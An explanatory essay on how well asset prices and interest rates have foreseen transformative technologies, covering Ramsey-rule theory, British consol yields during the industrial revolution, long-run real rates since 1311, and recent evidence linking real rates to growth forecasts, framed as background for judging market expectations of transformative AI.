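# How well financial markets have foreseen transformative technologies

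## How an expected technology shows up in prices

The price of a share or bond depends on the payments investors expect from it. A railway share's price reflects the dividends the line may pay in ten or thirty years, and a long government bond's price reflects interest due over decades. Old prices are therefore a record of what investors once expected. Economists and historians have used that record to study how well investors foresaw the effects of the machinery of the British industrial revolution, canals and railways, electricity and radio, and the internet.

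How well markets have foreseen past technologies matters for forecasting AI today. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI (AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution) would push up long-term interest rates. If markets are well informed, it argues, low rates therefore suggest that transformative AI is far off. Judging from history whether earlier markets were well informed requires some asset-pricing theory.

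### The present-value formula

The price of an asset is the sum of the payments that investors expect from it, each divided by a discount factor:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price today, D₁ the payment investors expect in one year, D₂ the payment they expect in two years, and r the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. Each payment is divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, which grows with the number of years t until the payment, so distant payments count for less.

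In theory, a share's price equals the discounted value of its expected dividends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, derives this result from the idea that competition removes riskless profits. A buyer who plans to sell a share after a year values it by one dividend and the resale price. The next buyer values it the same way, so the resale price depends on the next dividend and the next resale price. Repeating this step leaves only dividends, provided that the discounted resale price approaches zero in the far future.

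Suppose investors expect a share to pay £5 a year for ever, and they use a discount rate of 5%. Next year's £5 is worth £4.76 today, the payment twenty years off is worth £1.88, and all the payments together are worth £5 ÷ 0.05, or £100. Then investors learn of a new machine and expect the firm to pay £8 a year. At the old discount rate, the price rises to £160. If the expected payments stay at £5 and the discount rate rises to 7%, the price falls to £71. If both change at once, the price is £8 ÷ 0.07, or about £114, so a 60% rise in expected payments has raised the price by only 14%. If the discount rate had risen to 8%, the price would have stayed at £100, and somebody who watched only the share price would conclude that investors had not foreseen the machine's effect.

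### The Ramsey rule

Every asset's discount rate contains the return on a safe loan. With expected inflation subtracted, that return is the real interest rate, and the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, ties it to economic growth:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. Expected yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and θ (theta) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to being poor in one period and rich in another.

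Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 1% a year. The real rate is then 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%. If they come to expect growth of 3%, it rises to 1% + 1 × 3% = 4%. Over 25 years, a person's consumption rises by about 28% at 1% growth and more than doubles at 3%. People who expect to be twice as rich have little reason to go without now, so they save less and try to borrow more, and the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. The higher rate sharply lowers the price of existing long-term bonds. A promise of £100 in twenty years, adjusted for inflation, sells for £67 at a real rate of 2% and £46 at 4%.

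How much the real rate rises depends on θ, whose value economists have not settled. Chow and colleagues write the rule with 1/σ in place of θ and put the usual range of σ at 0.2 to 2, which means θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5. The same two-point rise in growth would then raise the real rate by one to ten points.

The simple rule also leaves out uncertainty. People who fear a bad outcome save as a precaution, which lowers the real rate. If growth is normally distributed, the rate falls by half of θ² times the variance of growth. With θ at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower the rate by two points, cancelling the whole effect in the example. The correction is tiny for ordinary growth, which varies by a few points, but it could matter for a technology that might either enrich everyone or ruin them.

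Expected growth can also fail to raise real rates for other reasons. If new goods keep an extra pound as valuable to the rich as to the poor, expected growth gives nobody a reason to save less. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, argue that if the gains from a technology go mainly to wealthy households that save much of their income, demand for safe bonds rises, and real rates can fall even as expected growth goes up. Rates can also rise without any expected growth, because anything that makes people doubt they will live to spend their savings has the same effect as a higher ρ.

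Only long-term real rates are useful here, because over a year or two high real rates tend to slow growth, as when a central bank tightens, whereas the Ramsey rule links high rates to high expected growth. Long-term real rates are hard to measure for the past. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, give a real rate directly, but the United States has issued them only since 1997. For earlier periods, a historian must take the yield on an ordinary bond and subtract a guess at the inflation that lenders expected.

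### Bonds, shares and the telephone

A safe bond pays the same amount whatever happens to any firm, so its real yield changes only when the terms on which the whole economy trades present for future consumption change. A change in expected growth is one of the main things that could cause this. Andrews and Farboodi study government bonds for this reason. A share price, by contrast, can move because the discount rate has changed or because the firm's prospects have, and the price alone does not separate the two.

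The telephone shows how a share price can move with one firm's prospects. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's history of booms and busts around new inventions, recounts how the National Bell Telephone Company tried to raise money in mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell first demonstrated his device. Shares with a face value of $100 sold for only $50. The company then settled its legal dispute with Western Union, the dominant telegraph operator, and the two agreed to stay out of each other's business. Within months the last batch of the same shares sold for $600 each. A telephone call was worth about as much to a customer as before, but Bell was now less likely to have to fight a rich competitor for the profits. A bond yield would not have reflected this change.

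Chow and colleagues add that a firm which makes a breakthrough may have no shares on the public market, and that a government may take a large part of the profits. They also show that faster growth can lower share prices in general. If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, and risk is left aside, the present-value formula shortens to P = D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend. Put the Ramsey rule in place of r and it becomes

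P = D/(ρ + (θ − 1)g)

When θ is 1, expected growth does not affect share prices, because it raises future dividends and the discount rate by amounts that exactly offset each other. When θ is 2 and ρ is 1%, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 3% cuts the price of the average share from 50 times its dividend to 25 times. When θ is below 1, faster expected growth raises share prices. Macroeconomists commonly choose values of θ above 1 and asset-pricing specialists choose values below 1, so even the direction of the effect is disputed. A stock market boom is therefore weak evidence that investors expect an economic boom.

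### General-purpose technologies, manias and bubbles

Few inventions are big enough to move g. A better loom or drug can make its owner rich without showing up in the interest rate. The inventions that might move g are general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, names steam, electricity, and information and communications technology as the historical examples.

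Even a perfectly accurate share price measures only the part of a technology's gains that goes to shareholders. The social return on an investment is everything society gets from it, including what customers save and what other firms learn, while the private return is what the investor keeps. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, puts the social return to innovation at several times the innovator's private return. A canal, for example, could lower the price of coal for a whole county and still disappoint its shareholders.

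"Bubble" is the most contested word in this literature. Its most common meaning is a price above the value of the payments that investors can expect from the asset. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025) reviewed 122 papers and found that 92 of the 110 that defined the term compared the price with some such underlying value. Others define a bubble by the path of the price alone, as a steep rise or a rise and a crash, and many statistical tests do the same. If expected profits soared and then collapsed, a price that followed them would be a bubble under the second definition but not the first. Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, objected to the term "internet bubble" on similar grounds, since most people at the time thought that the internet would revolutionise business.

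A mania is a period of rapid price rises and new share issues in one industry. Charles Kindleberger's history of financial crises made the term popular among economists, and he used it to stress irrational behaviour. But writers who disagree about whether investors in the British "railway mania" were irrational still use that name, so the word alone doesn't show that investors were irrational. Goldfarb and Kirsch call any sharp rise and fall a "boom and bust episode", and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which investors were fooled.

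### Four things investors could get right

The easiest test for markets to pass is whether prices reflected the technology's importance. The evidence is the combined value of the new industry's shares and the amount of money its firms raised.

It is hard to tell from a share price when investors expect a technology to pay off. At a discount rate of 5%, £100 is the right price for £5 a year for ever starting now, and also for about £13 a year for ever starting twenty years later. An investor who correctly foresees £5 a year for ever, but expects it twenty years too soon, pays £100 for something worth £38. Such delays are normal. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

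Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths can show when investors expect growth to change. If ρ is still 1% and θ is still 1, and investors expect growth of 1% for ten years and 3% afterwards, a ten-year inflation-linked bond yields 2%, a twenty-year bond about 3%, and a thirty-year bond about 3.3%, because each yield is roughly the average of the yearly rates over the bond's life. The same yields can help estimate how much the technology would raise growth, but only as precisely as θ is known.

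Judging whether investors foresaw the winners requires comparing firms. Investors might have been right about railways as a whole but put their money into the wrong lines, or into lines that competed their own profits away. Being right about any one of these questions implies little about the others, so it is unhelpful to ask simply whether "the market" foresaw electricity or the internet.

### Hindsight and survivors

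The outcome of an investment doesn't show whether the price was reasonable. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-five chance of working, and a share will pay £500 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring risk and the wait for payment, a sensible buyer pays £100. Four times in five, that buyer loses everything and looks foolish, and once in five, the buyer looks timid for not having offered more. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that in real episodes, too, a foolish purchase and a reasonable bet that failed look identical later, and that beliefs "may have been well informed but wrong", or crazy and right.

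Comparing prices with later dividends is still useful over long periods, when luck should even out. Robert Shiller did this in 1981 and concluded that American share prices swung far more than dividends could justify. But he assumed a constant discount rate, and if the rate changes, prices can vary a great deal while dividends hardly change. Any test of whether prices were right is therefore also a test of some theory of the discount rate, a problem that Fama pointed out in 1970 and that nobody has solved.

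The other mistake is to study only the technologies that succeeded. Suppose investors pay £100 for each of five inventions like the one above, and one works and becomes worth £500. That equals the total they paid, so as a group they priced all five correctly. A historian who looks only at the successful invention will conclude that the market saw a fifth of its value. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, call this "ex post selection bias", because researchers know that the revolution took place but investors at the time did not know that it would. Their examples of technologies that survived on a small scale without being widely adopted include airships. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute their larger theory that rational learning can produce bubble-like prices, but the selection bias does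 not depend on that theory.

Choosing episodes because they ended in a crash distorts the record by making crashes look like the usual result of new technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch complain that most books on financial crises never compare crises with quiet times. Their own study covers major innovations that set off a boom and others that did not.

Bond yields are less exposed to this problem, because governments borrow even when there is little innovation. But they can be compared with only a few growth accelerations, meaning lasting rises in a country's growth rate of output per head. The earliest that investors could have priced was the industrial revolution in Britain, where the government was already a heavy borrower.

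## Interest rates during the British industrial revolution

In 1751 the British government began issuing consols, bonds with no repayment date that paid a fixed sum every year. From 1757 they paid £3 for each £100 of face value. Investors traded consols freely, so dividing the payment by the market price gives a long-term interest rate, or yield, for the whole of the industrial revolution. The yield was 3% at a price of £100 and a little over 5% at £57.

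Clark's *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out* compares five-year averages of the consol yield with the returns that English charities earned on land and private loans. The table averages his figures by decade. Usury laws capped interest on private loans at 5%, so the private loan column gives his estimate of what lenders would have charged without the cap.

| Decade | Consol yield (%) | Return on farmland (%) | Implied rate on private loans (%) | Military spending (% of GDP) |
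|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 1760s | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 1770s | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1780s | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 1790s | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 1800s | 4.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| 1810s | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 1820s | 3.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1830s | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Clark's figures stop in 1839, but no lasting rise in interest rates followed. Ventura and Voth, in *Debt into Growth*, put the consol yield at a little over 3% in the 1870s.

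### War, peace and trust in the state

Consol yields rose in every major war and fell in every peace. The five-year average was 2.9% in 1750–54, before the Seven Years' War. It reached 5.1% in 1780–84, at the end of the American war, and 5.25% in 1795–99, early in the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Clark estimates that each extra 1% of GDP spent on the army and navy went with a rise of about 0.12 percentage points in the yield. Once he allowed for military spending, government borrowing made no measurable difference to the yield. After 1815 the yield fell from 4.8% to 3.6% within about a decade, even though rising bond prices and falling consumer prices pushed the market value of the debt to about twice GDP.

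Inflation accounts for part of the wartime rise in interest rates. During the French wars Britain stopped converting banknotes into gold, and prices climbed. Clark's figures for farm rents imply that prices rose by about 1.6% a year between 1760 and 1814, which would reduce a 4.8% yield to a real rate of about 3.2%. Prices fell after the war, so lenders who expected them to keep falling could expect a real return above the quoted yield.

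Lenders also worried that the state might not pay. Clark measured this fear using rent charges, which were perpetual fixed yearly payments secured on a particular house or piece of land. The Crown owned some of these and let landowners buy them back. Buying one back gave the landowner a completely safe return, because he no longer had to make the payment. Between 1794 and 1815, consols yielded on average 0.67 percentage points more than this return, after income tax. The gap had disappeared by the 1820s. Clark finds no obvious reason for the gap except doubt about the government's promises.

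Farmland, by contrast, earned between 3.2% and 4.0% in every decade from the 1760s, with no rise in the war years. Because rents tended to rise with prices, land was the closest equivalent to an inflation-linked bond in this period, and its return is a rough measure of the real interest rate.

### Growth was small and came late

Investors had little growth to foresee, according to Knick Harley's estimates of output, which build on his work with Nicholas Crafts. Subtracting workforce growth from output growth shows that output per worker rose by 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.5% from 1801 to 1831 and 1.1% from 1831 to 1860. Later estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues suggest only slightly faster growth.

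Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth checked these estimates using wages, rents and returns on capital instead of output. If the same quantity of labour, land and capital earns more in total than before, it must be producing more. They estimated that productivity grew about 0.1% a year before 1801, 0.5% over the next thirty years and 0.6% from then until 1860. Ventura and Voth, who reproduce both sets of figures, note that cotton output meanwhile rose 42-fold, but from a very low base.

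### The dispute over crowding out

In 1984 the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson blamed the French wars for this slow growth. Unless people saved more in total, buying government bonds left them with less to lend for houses and workshops, an effect economists call crowding out. Normally, private borrowers would have bid up interest rates, and the higher rates would have encouraged some extra saving. But Williamson reasoned that once private rates reached the legal ceiling, they could rise no further, so every extra pound the government borrowed took a pound from private investment. *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution* (Temin and Voth, 2005) reports that his model implied real income would have grown 1.5 percentage points a year faster without the wars, or about twice as fast as it did.

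If Williamson was right, interest rates in this period mostly reflected the government's need for money, and investors could have had high hopes for steam and cotton without affecting the rates private borrowers paid.

Joel Mokyr argued in 1987 that if government borrowing had crowded out private investment, real interest rates should have risen. In *Interest Rates and Crowding-Out During Britain's Industrial Revolution*, Heim and Mirowski (1987) found that real rates were lower during the French wars, although nominal rates were somewhat higher. They also doubted that savings moved easily between the market for government debt and the rest of the economy. In *Crowding Out during Britain's Industrial Revolution*, Black and Gilmore (1990) found that heavy borrowing after 1793 did raise interest rates, but with a delay. They used nominal rates to avoid guessing how quickly lenders adjusted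 to inflation, which is partly why the two pairs reached opposite conclusions.

Clark avoided the problem by looking at returns on land, houses and rent charges, which the usury laws did not cap. If savings had become scarce, he argued, people with cash would have demanded higher returns on these assets. Most of the country's buildings were homes, and he calculated that interest rates would have had to rise by half a percentage point to a full point to cut housing by a tenth, a rise that should be visible in the returns. He found no such rise for any of the three assets. House rents did not outpace building costs, and brick production kept up with GDP, although his brick figures are too noisy to rule out a substantial fall in years of heavy borrowing.

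He found an effect only in private bonds and mortgages, whose implied rate rose by about half a point for each one-point rise in the yield on consols. Some of his other evidence is thin, since his average return on rent charges in a few five-year periods comes from only two or three transactions.

Clark's result leaves open why people would have consumed less in order to lend to the government. In 1796 the government borrowed nearly 15% of GDP, and if investment did not fall, people must have cut their consumption by about that much. Foreign lending can't explain the borrowing, because foreigners held only about 2% of the debt by 1815. Clark suggests that rents were shrinking as a share of national income, so people who wanted an income from property bought government debt instead. He presents this as a possibility that still needs a proper model.

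### Rationing at Hoare's Bank

Temin and Voth think that Clark and the others were wrong to look at interest rates at all. A bank that cannot charge more than 5% has to turn borrowers away when money is short, so lending falls while the rate stays the same. They add that even without the law, a bank might refuse loans rather than raise its rate, since the people most willing to pay very high rates are often the least likely to repay. Adam Smith defended the legal ceiling on these grounds in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He feared that if the ceiling were 8% or 10%, most loans would go to "prodigals and projectors", meaning spendthrifts and promoters of speculative schemes.

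Temin and Voth measured the quantity of lending using the yearly balance sheets of Hoare's Bank, a private bank in London's West End, from 1702 to 1862. Early in the eighteenth century, 92% of its loans carried exactly the legal maximum rate. During the Seven Years' War, the bank wrote to a customer that "instead of lending out money, we have called it in on this occasion", because depositors were about to move their savings into government stock.

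Hoare's balance sheets are consistent with the letter. Lending was below its long-run trend in 68% of war years, compared with 37% of peacetime years, and the bank kept more of its assets in cash during wars. Each extra percentage point of yield on government bonds was associated with lending 14% to 17% further below trend. But a 10% rise in government debt reduced Hoare's lending by roughly 2% to 3.4%, a smaller effect than Williamson had assumed.

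Temin and Voth also compared lending with industrial output. In war years when Hoare's lending was below trend, output was about 6% below trend, and in war years when lending held up, output was above trend. The shortage of credit may not have caused the fall in output, because a severe war could have hurt both. The lending data also come from only one bank, whose rich customers lived close to the market for government debt. Temin and Voth use Hoare's because no other bank's balance sheets survive.

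By contrast, Palma and Sissoko (2022), in *Crowding in During the Seven Years' War*, conclude from the minutes of the Bank of England that war finance taught the Bank how to lend more to everybody. They accept that private borrowers had to pay 5% instead of 3% during that war. But the Bank's lending to private business averaged less than £500,000 in 1751–55 and more than five times as much in 1766–70, although interest rates and prices were similar in both periods.

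Based on the record of refused loans rather than either side's model, I think the evidence that credit was rationed in wartime is good, but the evidence that rationing halved Britain's growth is weak. Whether or not it did, the ceiling on private interest rates limits what we can infer about foresight from yields. The ceiling did not apply to consols, but it stopped a manufacturer who foresaw large profits from outbidding the government for savings, so his optimism could not push up the rate the government paid.

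### How much perfect foresight would have raised yields

The Ramsey rule gives a rough estimate of how much foresight would have raised interest rates. Suppose that lenders in 1760 had known Harley's growth rates in advance and had expected growth to stay at 1.1% a year after 1860. With θ at 1 and impatience at 3%, the real rate would be 3.2% until 1800, 3.5% until 1831 and 4.1% from then on. Averaging these rates over a consol's endless life, with the most weight on the early years, gives a yield of about 3.3% in 1760, compared with 3.2% if lenders had expected growth of 0.2% for ever. Foreseeing the entire industrial revolution would therefore have added about a tenth of a point to the consol yield, which the Seven Years' War had raised by more than eight times as much.

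The effect of foresight on yields would have grown as the decades of faster growth approached. On the same assumptions, the yield should have been about 3.7% in 1801 and 4.1% in 1831, the latter 0.9 points higher than with no change in growth. But war with France raised the yield by 1.4 points between 1790–94 and 1795–99 alone. Comparing peaceful years removes most of that disturbance. Consols yielded 2.9% in 1750–54 and 3.3% in 1835–39, about half the rise that foresight implies. If lenders in the 1830s expected prices to fall by half a percent a year, the real yield could have risen by the full amount.

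The evidence from farmland is inconclusive. Its return did not rise, but Clark's range of uncertainty for 1835–39 runs from 2.25% to 3.54%, which is wider than the change in question. Buyers who expected rents to grow would also have accepted a lower initial return, which would have hidden some of the effect.

A high θ is easier to test. Suppose θ was 5 and impatience was 2.2%, which keeps the starting rate at 3.2%. If lenders had foreseen the growth, the consol yield would have risen to about 5.2% in 1801 and 7.7% in 1831. The actual yield in 1830–34 was 3.5%. Either θ was well below 5, or lenders did not foresee the growth, or their own consumption was going to grow more slowly than the economy.

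### Whose consumption grew

That last possibility matters because the rule applies to people who can lend and borrow freely. Wage earners could not borrow against future wages, which in any case rose by only about 30% between 1760 and 1860. Ventura and Voth report that between 1770 and 1860 labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 47% and land's from 22% to 8%, while capital's rose from 18% to 45%. Combined with Harley's growth rates, these shares imply that total income from land less than doubled over those ninety years, while income from capital rose about twelvefold.

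Landowners and gentry were important buyers of consols. The Earl of Shelburne had 99% of his wealth in government debt when he died in 1751, and a century later Lord Monson complained "What an infernal bore is landed property" and recommended consols. If the number of landed families stayed the same, each family's income from land grew by only about 0.7% a year. The largest gains went to manufacturers, who had little reason to buy a bond paying 3% or 4% when their own businesses earned 10% or more. The people with the strongest reason to expect a richer future were therefore mostly absent from the bond market, where the Ramsey rule predicts that their expectations would have raised interest rates.

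### What contemporaries expected

The best-known economists of the time did not expect lasting growth of the kind that followed. Smith thought that Britain was still improving, but that soil, climate and trading position limited how wealthy any country could become. He also expected profits and interest to fall as a country accumulated capital. An investor who agreed with him and was optimistic about Britain would have expected consol yields to fall.

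Thomas Malthus argued in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population would grow until it had used up any increase in food, so workers could not stay better off for long. David Ricardo argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) that as the population grew, farmers would move on to worse and worse land, and the rising cost of food would reduce profits until investment stopped. He accepted that better machinery and imported grain could delay this. Ricardo had made his fortune dealing in government debt, so at least one professional bond trader doubted that growth could last.

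Their pessimism was reasonable on the evidence they had. Growth before 1760 had been about 0.1% a year, and nobody could have measured a change of a few tenths of a point. Britain held its first census only in 1801. Clark describes a 420-page history of the national debt, published in 1810 to alarm readers about the debt's size, that never compares it with national income. Savers who did not know the size of the economy could hardly have known its growth rate. Britain eventually escaped Ricardo's limit partly by importing food. Imports from Ireland, eastern Europe and the Americas surged from the 1780s and, as Clark notes, kept farm rents from rising much.

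### Why no share price registered the mills

Even an investor who foresaw the future of cotton had almost no way to buy a stake in it. The Bubble Act of 1720 prevented firms from selling shares to the public without special authorisation. English banks could have no more than six partners, which kept them small. According to Ventura and Voth, the law also limited loans to six months, which was too short to finance building a mill. Manufacturers therefore relied on their own profits and on money from family, friends and rich neighbours. They also needed much less money than the state did. A single large warship cost more than all the capital in the most expensive ironworks of the day.

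Ventura and Voth think that government debt helped these manufacturers. When landowners bought consols and spent less on improving their estates, they hired fewer workers. This kept wages lower and raised the profits of mill owners, who reinvested them in new mills. Their argument, which reverses Williamson's, depends on manufacturing having earned far more than government bonds, at first over 10% and later as much as 25%. Ventura and Voth call the evidence for those returns sketchy. But if even the lower figure is right, savings were not flowing to the most profitable use, and we can infer little from consol yields about what the new machines were worth.

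### The four questions

The usual evidence of whether investors recognised the technology's importance does not exist for the mills, which had no combined share value to track and no public share issues to count. Some people clearly did recognise it, because they lent to a cousin's spinning business or put every year's profit into more machines.

The gap between short-term and long-term interest rates might have shown when investors expected growth to pick up. Pickering (2025), in *Assessing the Interaction Between the Yield Curve and the Business Cycle*, compared consol yields with three-month rates from 1800 to 1913. A wider gap tended to precede faster growth, but only over the next eighteen months or so, and he traces this largely to the Bank of England raising short-term rates when it was losing gold. Between 1821 and 1870, consol yields even tended to move in the opposite direction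 from what correct forecasts of short-term rates would have produced.

Consols should have been most useful for judging the size of the growth acceleration, but what they show depends on θ. If θ was 5, lenders either missed the acceleration or did not share in it. If θ was 1, the expected rise in yields was too small to distinguish from the effects of war, inflation and doubts about the state.

Nobody can judge whether investors picked the winning firms, because the public could buy shares in canal companies but not in Richard Arkwright's mills or those of his rivals.

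## Real interest rates and growth over the long run

British growth before 1830 rose too little for its effect on consol yields to stand out against the effects of war. Since 1914, however, output per head in the main advanced economies has grown more than ten times as fast as it did between 1500 and 1800. Real interest rates are nonetheless much lower now than they were then, although they should be clearly higher if expected growth were the main influence on them.

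### Seven centuries of government borrowing

*Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022) has the longest series of real interest rates. It uses a dataset that Schmelzing built from more than 16,000 records of interest rates on government loans in Italy, Britain, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Spain, the United States and Japan, which together produced on average over 80% of the output of the advanced economies. The dataset covers long-term loans, similar on average to a modern ten-year bond, because governments borrowed this way for centuries before they regularly issued short-term debt. Venice turned its debts into a perpetual loan in 1262, whereas the US Treasury first auctioned a short-term bill in 1929.

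Schmelzing left out loans that rulers forced on their subjects, because the rates on these loans do not reflect what a willing lender would have demanded. In 1361, for example, the Holy Roman Emperor ordered German cities to lend him money at 0%. He also left out loans on which the borrower paid interest in goods.

Rogoff and his co-authors calculate real rates by subtracting expected inflation from bond yields. They estimate expected inflation as a weighted average of inflation over the previous seven years. Last year's inflation counts for 33%, the year before for 23%, and so on down to 3% for the seventh year back. If prices rose by 10% last year and by 2% in each of the six years before, expected inflation is 4.6%, so a bond yielding 6% has a real rate of 1.4%. They then average the eight countries, giving larger economies more weight. Their price data start in 1311, so the first year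 with seven earlier years of inflation data is 1318.

The resulting real rate falls by about 1.7 percentage points a century. Wars and crises pushed it away from this trend, but before 1914 about half of any deviation usually disappeared within two and a half years.

The table compares their period averages with the Ramsey rule. The rule uses growth in consumption per person, so the fourth column subtracts population growth from output growth, assuming that consumption grew as fast as output. The last column shows the real rate the rule predicts if θ is 1 and impatience is 1%.

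| Period | Output growth (%) | Population growth (%) | Growth per head (%) | Real interest rate (%) | Ramsey prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.31 | 11.17 | 1.31 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.87 | 1.19 |
| 1800–1914 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| 1914–2021 | 2.99 | 0.81 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 3.18 |

Growth per head was two percentage points higher in 1914–2021 than in 1500–1800, so the predicted real interest rate is also two points higher. The actual rate was 4.7 points lower. The rule could still hold if people had become more patient, but impatience would have had to fall from 5.7% a year to about −1%, so people after 1914 would have preferred to consume later rather than sooner. A θ of 0.5 only reduces the problem, since impatience would still have had to fall from 5.8% to almost zero.

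Subtracting population growth favors the theory. Chow and colleagues note that in models where people care less about their descendants than about themselves, population growth also raises the real rate. Population grew faster after 1800 than before, so these models predict an even larger rise in rates.

Rogoff and colleagues also filtered out all movements shorter than a hundred years from output growth and the real rate, and found a correlation of −0.45 between what remained. They describe this as statistically significant, but their 90% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.10, so the true correlation could be zero. Seven centuries contain only seven separate hundred-year stretches, which is very little evidence about such slow movements. Rogoff and colleagues find that growth and real rates moved together only from the second half of the twentieth century.

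### Default, patience and inflation

Some of the long decline in Schmelzing's rates probably reflects falling default risk, as Chow and colleagues suspect. They point to the sharp rise during the Napoleonic wars as a sign that the rates were not risk-free. Spain, France and the Dutch States General all defaulted in 1557, and Germany and Japan defaulted on part of their older debts after the Second World War. A lender who sees a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing half the loan needs 2.5 percentage points of extra interest to break even.

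Default risk is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The change in rates was 6.7 percentage points below the Ramsey prediction. For expected losses alone to explain this gap, lenders in 1500–1800 would have had to expect to lose half their money about once every seven or eight years, even if modern government bonds carried no risk. Lenders also want compensation for uncertainty, so the expected losses could have been smaller. But Clark's evidence from rent charges puts the extra return on British government debt at only 0.67 points during a war with France.

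Savings behaviour may have changed too. Rogoff and his co-authors mention a model by Radoslaw Stefanski and Alex Trew in which patient families have more children, so the population becomes more patient over the centuries. They also suggest that government bonds became easier to sell and that rising inequality may have played a part, though they don't test these explanations. Any of these changes could have lowered rates while growth was rising, so the negative correlation doesn't show that expecting faster growth lowers interest rates.

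The inflation formula is a bigger problem after 1914, when inflation was higher and less predictable. Chow and colleagues object in general to estimating expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected a rise of only 2.7% over the next. Averaging over a century doesn't remove this kind of error, because each year's inflation eventually enters the seven-year formula at full weight. Over a long period, the formula therefore subtracts roughly the inflation that occurred, whether or not lenders expected it. (Rogoff and his co-authors smoothed only a few extreme episodes, such as the German hyperinflation.) If lenders after 1914 underestimated inflation by two percentage points a year on average, they were expecting a real return of about 3%, close to the Ramsey prediction. This would not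 explain the very high rates before 1800.

Governments also held rates down directly. Between 1942 and 1951, for example, the US Federal Reserve bought enough government bonds to keep the long-term yield at or below about 2.5%, even when inflation was much higher. The average for 1914–2021 therefore includes years in which yields could not respond to expected growth.

Finally, the table uses actual growth, while the Ramsey rule depends on the growth that lenders expected over the life of the loan. Prominent economists such as Ricardo doubted that growth could last, so rates may have failed to rise after 1800 because few lenders expected faster growth. This explanation is weaker for later periods, because by 1900 lenders had seen several decades of sustained growth. Even if lenders still underestimated growth, that could explain why rates did not rise, but not why they fell.

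### Inflation-linked bonds and survey forecasts

Chow and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using better data from a much shorter period. They mainly use yields on inflation-linked bonds, which exist for fourteen countries in their sample, starting with Britain in 1985. They also use ten-year forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. Subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond gives a real rate that does not depend on past inflation.

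They then adjust for default using the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. They convert the swap price into a yearly probability of default and subtract that probability from the bond's yield. This correction is crude because it treats default as a total loss, even though they assume that lenders recover 60% of their money. They report that subtracting the swap price instead leaves the results significant and in the same direction.

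The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate was when forecast growth was one point higher. The first row compares the level of real rates with the level of growth forecasts. The other rows compare changes in a country's real rate with changes in its growth forecast.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
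|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All the estimates are positive. Chow and colleagues trust those based on changes more, because any constant error in measuring a country's real rate cancels out. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53, so when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, the real rate tended to be about half a point higher. Under the simple Ramsey rule this slope is θ, and 0.53 is near the bottom of the usual range for θ. A value that low would mean that faster expected growth raises share prices as well as interest rates.

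The estimate has since changed. In an interview quoted by the economist Scott Sumner, Halperin puts the slope at "something around one". The paper has also gone through several revisions, and Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth.

Changes in growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The share is highest over five years, when short-lived disturbances matter less. The data also provide little evidence about large changes in growth. Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because they thought these mostly reflected noise during crises. Most of the results hold when these cases are included, but the slope still comes mainly from small revisions. Nobody knows whether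 the slope would be the same for a jump of ten percentage points.

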